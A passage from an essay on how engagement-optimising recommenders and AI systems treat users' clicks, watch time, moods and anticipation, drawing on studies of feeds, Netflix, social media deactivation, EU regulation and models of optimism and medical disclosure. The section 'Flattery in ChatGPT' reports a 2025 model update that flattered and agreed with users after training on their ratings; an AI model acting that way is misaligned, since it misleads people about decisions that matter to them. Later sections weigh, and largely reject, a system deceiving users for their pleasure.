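After the first observation, the site's best guess is that the person likes browsing. After the report of a low mood, the best guess is that they have an urge to browse but don't enjoy it. But this answer depends heavily on the chances in the table, which are assumptions about how each kind of person behaves. If people who like browsing often do it late at night when they are tired and gloomy, their chance of a lower mood might be 0.5 instead of 0.1. On the same evidence, liking the browsing would then be slightly more likely than the urge, by 49% to 46%. A small survey of the kind Kleinberg and colleagues suggest could improve these numbers, but only if the site assumes that people's reports of their mood are roughly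 true.

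## What engagement-optimising systems learn and amplify

Few platforms test their users' motives in these ways. Most feeds learn from clicks, viewing time and replies, and show people more of whatever produces them. A click comes before a person has seen the item, viewing time builds up while they look at it, and a reply comes afterwards, so these signals carry different information about what the person got from it.

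### What each signal records

People choose whether to click on a video after seeing only its title and thumbnail, so a click reflects how good they expect the video to be, or how strongly the thumbnail attracts them, but not how much they will enjoy watching it. Viewing time depends partly on the outcome, because people often leave a video that bores them. But they may also stay because they are waiting for something the title led them to expect, because the next video started automatically, or because they have fallen asleep. Of the three, a rating given afterwards depends most on the outcome, but it measures remembered utility, so it has the same faults as the cottage ratings described earlier.

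Lerman argues that fast, emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent than considered judgments, which makes them easier to predict. A system trained to predict behaviour would then rely on them most, and the content it showed people would provoke more of the same reactions for it to learn from. This is an argument rather than a finding, but people who work on ranking have noticed something similar. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of 18 experts, including staff from seven large platforms. Participants had generally found that actions taking more effort or intention, such as writing a long comment, bookmarking a post or following its author, better predicted whether a user would keep coming back.

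Some engagement has little to do with the person's own enjoyment. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had engaged with something, or avoided doing so, to influence what other people saw.

### A model of staying too long

A platform may sincerely want to make its users happy and treat longer sessions as a sign of success. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this can backfire, as with the smart pantry described earlier.

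In this model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to visit the platform at all, and it correctly foresees how long the impulsive self is likely to keep the user there.

Each item is worth v to the reflective self for as long as it remains interested. After each item, it is still interested with probability q. The probability that an item triggers the impulsive self is p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. Looking at an item also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. The average length of a session, in items, and its average net benefit are

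Length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the person wanted to see. The second covers the extra items they see after losing interest, each of which has no value to them and lowers their benefit by W. If the benefit would be negative, the person stays away.

Suppose that for the holiday browser W is 1, v is 3 and q is 0.8, so they want to see an average of five listings an evening. The table shows what happens if the site makes each listing more likely to leave them wanting another, without making the listings any better.

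| Moreishness (p) | Extra listings | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | – | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

As p rises to 0.9, sessions become almost three times as long and the benefit falls by 90%. If p rises slightly further, the person abruptly stops using the site. An engineer who saw only session lengths would have no warning, because every earlier increase in p had seemed to be an improvement.

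Viewing 14 listings a night could also be good for the person. If the site found houses that held their interest for 14 listings, with no moreishness, the benefit would be 28 instead of 1. The site's records would show the same session length in both cases.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the feed with the longest sessions is not the best one for the user, it must be either more moreish than the best feed, or both slower to satisfy the user and less valuable per item. The second problem can arise even without an impulsive self. If the site showed worse houses, worth 2 each, and the person had to look at eight to find what they wanted, the session would grow from five listings to eight but the benefit would fall from 10 to 8.

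Moreishness is not always bad, because people often enjoy the things they find hard to put down. Suppose the value of each listing is 3 + p instead of 3. The benefit then rises from 10 to about 11.5 as p goes from 0 to 0.55. Beyond that, sessions keep getting longer but the benefit falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.94.

A platform can find out which situation it is in by asking people how long they wanted to stay. If the holiday browser wanted to see five listings and saw nine, the four extra ones imply a p of 0.8. But a platform shouldn't minimise regretted time alone, since people who never visit have nothing to regret. It could also check how satisfaction changes with session length. If satisfaction rises at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and very moreish.

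The model shows how engagement could mislead a well-meaning platform, but not how often this happens, because the paper doesn't fit it to real users. It also defines what is good for the person by the reflective self's view. Someone who enjoyed scrolling until midnight might object to counting the last hour as worthless. The impulsive self could represent an urge or a habit, and the model doesn't distinguish between them. Any pleasure in imagining a trip would have to be part of v.

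### Clickbait and short experiments

Clickbait titles such as "Check this before you book a cottage" often work by creating a curiosity gap, telling people just enough to make them want the rest. The table compares three invented videos, each shown to 100 people.

| Video | Clicks | Minutes watched | Viewers glad they watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest title | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| Clickbait, answer at the start | 20 | 10 | 2 |
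| Clickbait, answer at the end | 20 | 60 | 2 |

Ranking by clicks puts both clickbait videos above the honest one. Ranking by watch time puts the honest video above the first clickbait video but below the second, whose viewers are still waiting for the answer. Only ranking by the last column puts the honest video first.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed several quality measures from its feed ranking for a random group of users. The biggest effects came from removing the penalties for clickbait and for pages that exist mainly to carry advertising. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

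YouTube saw a similar reversal when it lowered the ranking of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Platforms usually base launch decisions on experiments lasting one or two weeks, which in both cases would have favoured the worse content.

The most likely explanation is that people expected too much from clickbait, which is a forecasting error, and slowly learned to expect less. But they might also have come to resent their urge to click and used the site less to avoid it. Activity records can't distinguish these explanations. There is little reason to think savouring played much part, since someone who clicks on a headline gets the answer within minutes.

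### Watch time and surveys at YouTube

In 2012, YouTube began ranking videos by a combination of clicks and watch time, rather than by clicks alone. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company reported that clicks fell at first but that more users kept coming back in the long run. This supports the view that many clicks had reflected expectations the videos didn't meet. It is weaker evidence that watch time measures enjoyment, because people also return to a site out of habit.

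YouTube later added satisfaction surveys. It asks a small share of viewers what they thought of a video, trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, and uses the predictions in its ranking. These surveys measure the outcome more closely than viewing time does. Because YouTube chooses whom to ask, the answers don't come only from people who tend to use feedback buttons.

The predictions are rough, though. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its model explained only about 4% of the variation in actual answers. People also tend to give everything four or five out of five. To spread the answers out, one YouTube survey offered "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding" above a single negative option. Several platforms said at least one of their survey models correlated with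 whether users stayed long term, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

### Facebook's turn to comments and shares

In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, such as comments and shares. Most public evidence of the effects comes from leaked company documents that Cunningham and colleagues summarise. In one test, the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. In a survey of 100,000 people, those with the new ranking reported the same general well-being as those who had kept the old one for six months. Other large tests found little or no change in people's satisfaction with their feeds.

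Despite these results, the change may have had larger effects on some users. An average effect of 1% could come from a 10% effect on a tenth of users and none on the rest, and some users may have gained while others lost.

Comments are hard to interpret because people write them for different reasons. Someone might congratulate a friend on a new baby, reply to an aunt who would be hurt by silence, or tell a stranger that they are wrong. The first comment probably reflects something the person values, the second social pressure and the third an urge to argue, but all three count as successes for a model that predicts comments. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they later say they dislike them. By 2021, the company had stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political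 posts.

### Political posts on Twitter

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) directly asked 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 whether they wanted what their feed showed them. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read both sets in random order, without being told which was which, and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

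Participants slightly preferred the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking to the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the most recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking, so more time did not mean that people wanted the political tweets they saw.

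The political tweets chosen by the ranking expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and readers felt angrier, by 0.37. Readers also felt worse about people on the other political side. Across all tweets, however, they felt more of every emotion the study measured, including happiness. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make people happier and less upset, reasoning that a platform wants its users to return in a good mood.

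Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person said they most wanted. It was less angry and partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. People's considered wishes can therefore be one-sided too. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

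The study is good evidence that engagement and stated preference differ for political content, but it provides less evidence about why. A person might reply to an infuriating tweet on impulse, out of a sense of duty, or because their friends are all discussing it. They might also be glad to have read an upsetting tweet about a real injustice.

A later study of the same platform, by then called X, suggests that replies are part of the cause. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their personal values, such as tradition, caring for others and independence. A language model identified the values expressed in the posts available to each person. People tended to follow accounts that shared their values (average correlation 0.30). But among posts from those accounts, the ranking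 tended to promote ones expressing values the person held less strongly (correlation −0.15).

| Type of engagement | Correlation with own values, Democrats | Correlation with own values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted what they agreed with, but their replies had almost no connection with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, yet Epstein and colleagues report that X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, a post with a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.27, higher than the 0.20 for a post with a 20% chance of a like. X could therefore show many more disagreeable posts to someone who argues with a few.

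Epstein and colleagues call for experiments to test this explanation. Their engagement data came from only 149 people over 24 hours, and the ranking was much further from Democrats' values than from Republicans'. In a replication, the ranking aligned slightly with Republicans' values. A mismatch with someone's values also doesn't prove they disliked the post, since some people enjoy an argument.

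### Better recommendations at Netflix

Netflix is a useful comparison because its subscribers pay for the service and few of them watch a drama to please their friends. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), who all worked at Netflix, report an experiment with more than 8.5 million subscribers from February to April 2025. For 60 days, one group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix made.

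The improved recommender mostly replaced the biggest hits with moderately popular titles that suited the individual viewer. Subscribers who received its recommendations watched for 0.37% longer and played 1.2% more titles. They also found more to like, watching 1.3% more titles for at least 30 minutes (or to the end, if shorter) and giving a thumbs-up to 0.57% more.

However, the share of titles that people watched for at least 30 minutes fell slightly, as did the share that received a thumbs-up. The shares watched for 15 or 45 minutes showed no clear change. These shares can fall even when every viewer benefits. Suppose someone used to watch four films and like three of them. With better recommendations, they watch six and like four. The share they like falls from 75% to 67%, but they enjoy one more film. Aridor and colleagues think something like this happened, because the more titles people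 played, the less well the later ones suited them. When they tried to allow for the extra viewing, they couldn't tell whether the newly chosen titles were better or worse than the old ones.

Whether the extra viewing was good for people depends on what they would otherwise have done. In the study's model, recommending a title adds a bonus to its decision utility. Suppose a film is worth −0.5 to someone compared with going to bed, and the bonus is 1. The film's decision utility is then 0.5, so they watch it. If the bonus represents effort saved on searching, it is a real benefit and they are right to watch. If it represents the pull of a large picture at the top of the screen, they would have been better off going to bed. Aridor and colleagues favour the first interpretation, but viewing records are consistent with both.

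This experiment is the best evidence here that optimising for engagement can help people find things they like, but it doesn't measure their welfare or examine anticipation. A subscriber who enjoys reading about films and adding them to a list might gain little from a system that gets them to press play sooner.

### What happens when people stop

Experiments that take an app away from people can test whether they use it mostly because they enjoy it, which their usage alone can't show. If enjoyment is the main reason, they should feel worse without the app. Kleinberg and colleagues note that people in such experiments don't seem less happy, and that some seem happier.

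The best-known example is *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), in which the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and reported slightly higher well-being (about 0.09 standard deviations). They also used Facebook much less after the experiment ended.

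A second experiment, *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022), tried to separate habit from problems of self-control. Participants who were temporarily paid to use social media less continued to use it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that part of their earlier use had been habit. Others could set limits on their own future screen time, and this reduced their use substantially. People who already used their phones exactly as much as they wanted would have no reason to set binding limits. The researchers estimate from an economic model of these results that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, though the figure depends on the model's assumptions.

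A much larger study by Allcott and colleagues, conducted before the 2020 US election, found smaller benefits. People who deactivated Facebook for six weeks reported an emotional state 0.06 standard deviations better than people who deactivated it for only the first week. For Instagram, the difference was 0.04.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that heavy use must make people happy, but the average benefits of stopping are small. The experiments also leave social pressure mostly in place. Someone who leaves Facebook while their friends stay may miss invitations and jokes, so the experiments can't show how people would feel if everyone left together. Participants also knew they had stopped, and some may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

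### Flattery in ChatGPT

AI assistants can learn from users' approval in a similar way. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT within days of releasing it, because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The company's tests before release had looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the model, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

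Someone who asks whether to leave their job and open a guesthouse can give the answer a thumbs-up after reading it, but they don't yet know how the guesthouse will do, which is the outcome that matters most to them. If the answer calls the plan brilliant, the rating can include the pleasure of looking forward to a success that may never come, as well as the simpler pleasure of praise. OpenAI's ratings don't show how much each contributed. Neither pleasure looks much like an urge or a habit, since a person can sincerely like a flattering answer and still be worse off for having received it.

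### Regulators and addictive design

In 2026, European regulators accused two large social media companies of breaking the law with some of these designs. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February, the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations (European Commission, 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*). It preliminarily found that TikTok didn't properly assess whether these features harm users' well-being, and that the app's screen-time tools are too easy to dismiss.

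The Commission drew on TikTok's risk assessments and internal data, published research, and interviews with experts on behavioural addiction and other subjects. It criticised TikTok for ignoring possible signs of compulsive use, including how much time children spend on the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge "categorically false" DSA addictive design findings*). In July, the EU made a similar accusation against Facebook and Instagram and demanded that their owner, Meta, disable infinite scrolling (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Facebook and Instagram ordered to dismantle design features EU calls addictive*).

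How often people open an app is worth examining because, in the surveys described earlier, frequent checking was more closely related to wanting than time spent was. But a teenager may open TikTok at one in the morning because of an urge, because they can't sleep, or because their friends are sending them videos. These indicators justify a closer look, but they don't show that the person is using the app compulsively. The case against TikTok doesn't depend entirely on whether use is compulsive, because part of the complaint is that the company failed to investigate the risk.

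The Commission wants TikTok to consider disabling infinite scrolling over time and to introduce effective breaks. Kleinberg and colleagues' model can be used to estimate when breaks would help. Suppose one item in ten in the holiday browser's most compelling feed (p = 0.9) is a break that has no value or moreishness and doesn't change their interest in the listings. The average session falls from 14 items to about 10, and its benefit rises from 1 to about 5. In a feed with no moreishness, the same breaks would reduce the benefit slightly, from 10 to 9.4. A rule that helps people who struggle to stop may therefore only slightly inconvenience others.

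### What engagement gets right

The main defence of ranking by engagement is that people use a service less without it. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms have kept some users on feeds ordered mainly by time, and that these users spend less time there and are less likely to stay. In experiments in 2020, such feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. In a long-running Twitter experiment, users with such feeds saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These differences persist for months or years, by which time users would probably have noticed if ranked feeds offered only false promises. When Facebook stopped penalising clickbait, for example, people eventually used it less.

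Lasting use can still come from habit, or from needing to be where one's friends are. The comparisons also test complete ranking systems, which include quality measures as well as predicted engagement. On Facebook, moving to a feed ordered by time increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70%, which may be evidence for those quality measures rather than for ranking by engagement. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking by engagement keeps users coming back, but that adding survey answers and quality measures keeps more of them.

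Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Suppose p never exceeds 0.1 and the average value per listing is within 0.1 of 3 for every feed the site could offer. If the best feed for the holiday browser has sessions of about five listings, choosing the feed with the longest sessions instead reduces their benefit by at most about 1.3 units, out of roughly 10. A site with plain listings and no alerts might meet these conditions, but a video app that mixes lectures, clickbait and clips that are hard to stop watching does not, so its engineers need other evidence of which videos people are glad to have watched.

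## Whether anticipation should count as a benefit

An engineer who wanted to rank holiday listings by how much good they do would have to decide how much good an evening of daydreaming does for someone who doesn't book. Evidence that the person enjoyed the evening isn't enough to decide this, because under some theories of well-being such enjoyment doesn't count as a benefit.

The argument for counting anticipation as a benefit is that savouring feels good, and what feels good to a person is good for them, at least when nothing else is at stake. A system meant to serve the person should therefore count savouring as a benefit and, by the same reasoning, dread as a harm.

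### How much pleasure there is to count

Savouring feels good by definition, but people who seem to look forward to something may not be savouring it. As described earlier, thinking about a planned experience went with a gain of only one or two points of happiness out of 100, thinking about a future pleasure can also be painful, and an urge can keep someone browsing without any pleasure. A site that counted every minute of browsing as savouring would mostly be measuring engagement again.

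Including dread also changes the total. Suppose a notice that only one cottage is left gives two people an extra unit of savouring each and makes a third person anxious about missing out. If dread is three times as strong as savouring, the notice does three units of harm and two of good.

### Rival views of what is good for people

Hedonism is the view that whatever feels good is good for a person, so a hedonist has no reason to treat an hour of looking forward to the beach differently from an equally pleasant hour on it. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, Jeremy Bentham's original utilitarianism was about happiness and suffering, while later versions generally moved towards fulfilling people's preferences.

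Discounted utility, the theory of choice over time that Paul Samuelson published in 1937, counts only outcomes. *Self-delusion in the pursuit of happiness* (Sommervoll, 2010) compares the people this theory describes to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe form of amnesia, because a plan has value to them only while they carry it out. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) calls the theory somewhat inconsistent because the people it describes care about future pleasures when they plan but get no pleasure from expecting them.

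Someone who thinks only outcomes matter can admit that looking forward is pleasant and still refuse to count it. Counting both the pleasure of looking forward to Portugal and the pleasure of the trip doesn't count the trip twice, because a person can have either pleasure without the other, as the earlier examples of a cancelled trip and a surprise trip showed. A better objection is that a system rewarded for raising hopes could earn a high reward without ever delivering anything. That is a good reason to restrict how a system creates savouring, but it doesn't show that savouring is worthless.

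Preference utilitarians hold that a person's life goes well when they get what they want, regardless of how they feel. On this view, spending an evening daydreaming is good for someone who wants to do that. The view also explains well what is wrong with a fake booking confirmation, which might make the holiday browser happy for months but wouldn't give them the real cottage they wanted.

One weakness of counting anticipation as a benefit because people want it is that people can want things for bad reasons, as when a price alert sets off an urge. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that preferences change and conflict across contexts, and that expected utility theory does not say which preferences are acceptable. Economists who infer preferences only from choices have a further difficulty, because choices may not clearly reveal feelings. Andrew Caplin recalls in *Anticipatory Utility* that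 many theorists thought the rules forbade modelling forces such as fear, which affect ordinary choices only indirectly. He replies that the same rule would forbid modelling utility and beliefs.

A third view gives weight only to desires that people endorse on reflection. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires about which desires to have, such as wanting not to want one. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) applies this distinction to recommenders. Someone who watches a video for twelve seconds may want more like it or may think such videos are a waste of time, so a recommender would have to ask people what they want it to show them.

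Brown and Frankfurt mainly ask whether people are being themselves, which may not be the same as whether their lives are going well. Still, their distinction fits someone who enjoys looking at cottages until midnight and wishes they didn't. A hedonist might reply that the wish could come from a strict upbringing rather than from anything bad about browsing. Brown accepts that people sometimes form a preference only when someone asks about it, so a question such as "Do you want to waste less time here?" could produce the regret it is meant to measure.

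The view that only outcomes count is the least convincing of these, and the only one that gives a system reason to ignore savouring that a person enjoys, wants and approves of. The others disagree about pleasures that rest on a mistake.

### When a rosier belief pays

False hope is the hardest case for anyone who counts anticipation as a benefit, because it can feel as good as justified hope. Brunnermeier and Parker ask which beliefs would give a person the highest average well-being over time, including what the person feels while looking forward. Optimism raises this average by making waiting more pleasant, but lowers it by leading to worse decisions.

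Suppose the holiday browser is deciding how much to spend on a beach cottage, and the weather has an even chance of being good. Each £100 spent adds 10 units of pleasure in good weather and none in bad weather. Spending s hundred pounds means giving up other things worth s²/2 units. A person who thinks good weather has probability b will spend 10b hundred pounds. In the table, savouring is worth a fifth of the net benefit the person expects.

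| Believed chance of good weather | Spending | Savouring | Average outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (accurate) | £500 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| 60% | £600 | 3.6 | 12.0 | 15.6 |
| 70% | £700 | 4.9 | 10.5 | 15.4 |
| 80% | £800 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 14.4 |
| 100% | £1,000 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

A little optimism increases well-being because spending slightly too much barely worsens the outcome. Raising the believed probability from 50% to 51% adds about 0.1 to savouring and takes only 0.005 from the outcome. Brunnermeier and Parker show that small biases typically have this effect, and that accurate beliefs are best in general only if well-being excludes anticipation. Larger biases worsen the outcome more, and in this example the best belief is about 62%.

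The answer depends heavily on how much savouring is worth. In Brunnermeier and Parker's basic model, expecting something counts as much as having it. With that weight, the person in the example would do best to feel certain of good weather, although the trip would then be worth nothing on average after its cost.

The model also explains why some people buy lottery-like assets that lose money on average. A small chance of a huge gain lets them dream at little cost. They can overestimate their odds, but they have to buy a ticket to believe they will win. Brunnermeier and Parker assume that people don't know their beliefs are biased and that the bias arises unconsciously, so the person browsing holidays couldn't decide to expect sunshine.

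In this model, optimism helps only by making the wait more pleasant, and it harms any decision it affects. In *Optimal choice and beliefs with ex ante savoring and ex post disappointment*, Gollier and Muermann (2009) point out that people might therefore prefer fewer options, because they could then be more optimistic without choosing badly. For example, once the holiday browser has paid for a cottage and can't cancel, expecting good weather no longer affects how much they spend.

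Expecting sunshine could make rain more disappointing. Gollier and Muermann include this disappointment in their model by making the same outcome feel worse to someone who expected more. They cite an experiment in which recreational basketball players who were more overconfident about their shots enjoyed the results less on average. In their model, longer waits favour more optimism because there is more time to savour it. Consistent with this, people tend to lower their expectations when they are about to find out how they did.

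Disappointment can remove the whole benefit of optimism. In the table, each unit of benefit the person expects adds 0.2 in savouring. Suppose disappointment subtracts 0.2 for each unit by which the expected benefit exceeds the average benefit received. A person who believes in a 60% chance of good weather expects a benefit of 18 and gets 12 on average, so disappointment subtracts 1.2. Their total falls to 14.4, below the 15.0 they would get from an accurate belief. Whether an optimistic belief leaves someone better off therefore depends on how much they savour and how badly disappointment hurts, and a booking site has little information about either.

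### The trip to Rio that never happens

Someone can also gain from false hope when they correctly judge how good a trip will be but are wrong about when they will take it. Sommervoll gives the example of Sheila, who has won a trip to Rio and can go this year, next year or the year after. Suppose the trip is worth 10, planning to go next year gives her 2 units of pleasure this year, and she values next year's utility at 90% of this year's. Going now is worth 10 and going next year is worth 2 + 9 = 11, so she postpones. A year later she makes the same comparison and postpones again, and in the third year she has to go. Counting every year equally, she has had 2 + 2 + 10 = 14.

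Sheila does worse if she foresees her own behaviour. She knows that she would postpone again next year, so she can only choose between going now, worth 10, and going in the third year, worth 9.9 today. She goes now. Sommervoll proves that someone who never learns can gain an extra year of anticipation for each year they postpone, while someone who understands themselves can gain at most one extra year in total. With ten years to choose from, a Sheila who doesn't foresee her behaviour would get 28.

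In another version, retired people plan a year in Rio without knowing how long they will stay healthy. Under some restrictive conditions, even those who understand themselves believe each year that they will go the next year, and nobody ever goes. Sommervoll describes their long-run utility as "pure anticipation".

These people look forward to next year's trip but don't remember last year's plan, so they never feel let down. Real people do remember, and Loewenstein expected them to stop believing their new dates. A friend of Sheila's would probably notice too. The first Sheila also did better partly because the second had no way to commit herself. If the second Sheila could make an unchangeable booking for next year, she would get 2 + 10 = 12 without fooling herself. A site that offered such bookings could give her half the benefit of self-delusion without deception.

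### Controlling what a person knows

In these models, people form the false beliefs themselves, but a recommender could also create them deliberately, for instance by showing photographs taken on the sunniest day of the year or hiding reviews that mention the motorway.

Some pleasures depend on people not knowing something. Stuart Armstrong gives the example of a murder mystery. Most viewers don't want to know who the killer is at the start, and people who play games with hidden information don't want to see all of it. Even if all that matters is their enjoyment of finding out, a system that tried to maximise that enjoyment would still have to control what they know.

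Hiding information seems harmless in a murder mystery because viewers know that the film does it, have chosen to watch, and can look up the ending. Someone whose booking site hides bad reviews hasn't agreed to have information hidden and may spend money because of it.

Doctors face a more serious version of this problem. Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, consider how much an expert who cares about someone should tell them when beliefs affect how they feel. Barigozzi and Levaggi (2005), in *New Developments in Physician Agency*, explain the model. A patient is waiting for an operation that may be low-risk or high-risk. The doctor knows which it is. Some patients want to know and others don't. For a patient who would rather not know, the feeling of waiting has the value

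a × p − b × (p − ½)²

Here p is the probability the patient assigns to the operation being low-risk. The first term makes good news pleasant, and the second makes any definite news unpleasant. Suppose a and b are both 4. A patient who knows nothing has p = ½ and a value of 2. Good news gives 3 and bad news gives −1. Finding out therefore gives 1 on average, so this patient is better off not knowing.

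A kind doctor would rather say nothing to this patient, but would also want to share good news, because good news gives the patient 3 and silence gives 2. The patient realises this and takes silence to mean bad news. Silence then feels as bad as hearing the bad news, and the doctor ends up telling every patient everything. The patient gets 1 on average instead of 2, although the doctor only wanted to help. A firm rule against telling this patient either way would solve the problem if the patient could rely on the doctor to follow it.

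Caplin and Leahy conclude that a utility function based, as usual, on revealed preference cannot show how much to tell people. A booking site would have the same problem, because its record of someone's choices doesn't show how they would feel about news they haven't heard.

Raising hopes through advice can also fail. In Kőszegi's *Emotional Agency* (2006), a doctor who cares about a patient's feelings as well as their health is tempted to recommend whichever treatment would suggest good news. Suppose half of patients have a good prognosis. Aggressive treatment is worth 10 to those patients and 3 to the rest, while palliative care, which relieves symptoms, is worth 4 to anyone. If the doctor recommends aggressive treatment to a trusting patient with a bad prognosis, the patient expects 10 and gets 3. If feelings count as much as health, the total is 13, compared with 8 for honestly recommending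 palliative care, where the patient expects 4 and gets 4.

Once patients know that doctors do this, they learn nothing from the recommendation. They expect 6.5 on average and get 6.5. With honest recommendations, both averages would have been 7, so trying to raise patients' hopes has made them less hopeful and less healthy. Kőszegi calls this self-defeating, and finds that the problem gets worse the more feelings matter. Publicly committing to rules about what to recommend can help.

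Concealment is easier if the adviser might have no news. Kőszegi finds that a caring adviser will then share good news and hide bad news, unless hiding it would lead to a very serious mistake. Similarly, a site might not mention construction next door if guests can't tell whether it knew. The patients he models also understand their doctors' motives, but new users of a site may not, so the site could mislead them for longer. The doctors in these models want only what is best for the patient, while a site may profit from hopes that do its users no good.

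### The charge of paternalism

A system that shields people from bad news decides for them what they can bear. Fifty years ago, doctors commonly did this by not telling patients about a terminal cancer diagnosis, according to THIS Institute's *A defence of causing patients to worry*. Wynia (2004) defends a narrow version of the practice, in which a doctor may withhold information if full disclosure would cause great psychological harm.

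Cox and Fritz (2025) argue in *In Defence of Causing Patients to Worry* that weighing the consequences often favours telling patients about an uncertain diagnosis, even if it worries them. They accept that patients differ and that doctors can't easily predict a patient's reaction, and they want doctors to check that they aren't projecting their own values onto the patient. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *Do patients want all the info available from their doctors* gives a practical reason for disclosure. People who know whether they will develop Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, can plan their families and finances. The researcher Russell Golman adds that people often recover from bad news better than they expect, so fear of the news may be a poor guide to its effect.

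One reply to the charge of paternalism is that nobody can avoid influencing what people hope for. *Information Greenhouse* (2024), which studies how doctors could persuade people to take medical tests they fear, points out that what doctors disclose affects patients' decisions even when nobody planned it. Similarly, a rental site has to show some photograph first. This is a good reason to choose the order of the photographs carefully, but it doesn't justify hiding the motorway.

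Another reply is that people often want guidance. In research described by Chicago Booth, people judged advisers who gave paternalistic advice on a difficult medical decision to be more competent and more helpful than advisers who left the decision entirely to them. But someone who wants a recommendation may also want to know the facts behind it.

The most convincing reply is that some people ask not to be told. British doctors must discuss the risks that matter to a patient, unless the patient doesn't want to hear them. A site could similarly let people hide prices while they daydream, or hide the score of a match they plan to watch. Respecting such a request isn't paternalistic, provided the person can change their mind and the site warns them before they make an expensive mistake.

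Refusing to count anticipation as a benefit can be paternalistic too. Suppose a travel site's designers decided that people browsing holidays should either book a trip or do something more useful, and hid the listings after twenty minutes. The designers would be putting their own view of a good evening ahead of their users' view.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems should meet standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of simply satisfying preferences. For a booking site, a good travel agent might be the right model. The agent could show a client villas they can't yet afford, but shouldn't tell them a villa is available when it isn't.

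### When anticipation should count

A system could reasonably count anticipation as a benefit it should try to produce if the person's expectations are accurate, they endorse spending their time anticipating, and doing so doesn't keep them from an outcome they want more.

Accuracy means having roughly the right idea of how likely the outcome is and what it would be like. A person can have this and still vividly imagine something unlikely. Endorsement means that the person would approve of the activity if they thought about it calmly. A site can learn this only by asking neutrally. Crowding out depends on what the person would otherwise do. An hour of browsing does little harm if it replaces a dull television programme, but more if it replaces sleep or a trip they keep putting off.

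A hedonist will object to the accuracy condition, because Sheila's false hopes were pleasant and brought her total to 14. The hedonist is right that pleasure based on a mistake is still pleasure. But to deceive Sheila for her own benefit, a system would have to know how much she savours anticipation, how she handles disappointment and whether she will stop trusting it, and she can't agree to a deception she doesn't know about. The condition therefore makes more sense as a limit on what a system may do than as a claim about what is good for her. If she became too optimistic on her own, the system could count her pleasure as real and still give her accurate dates.

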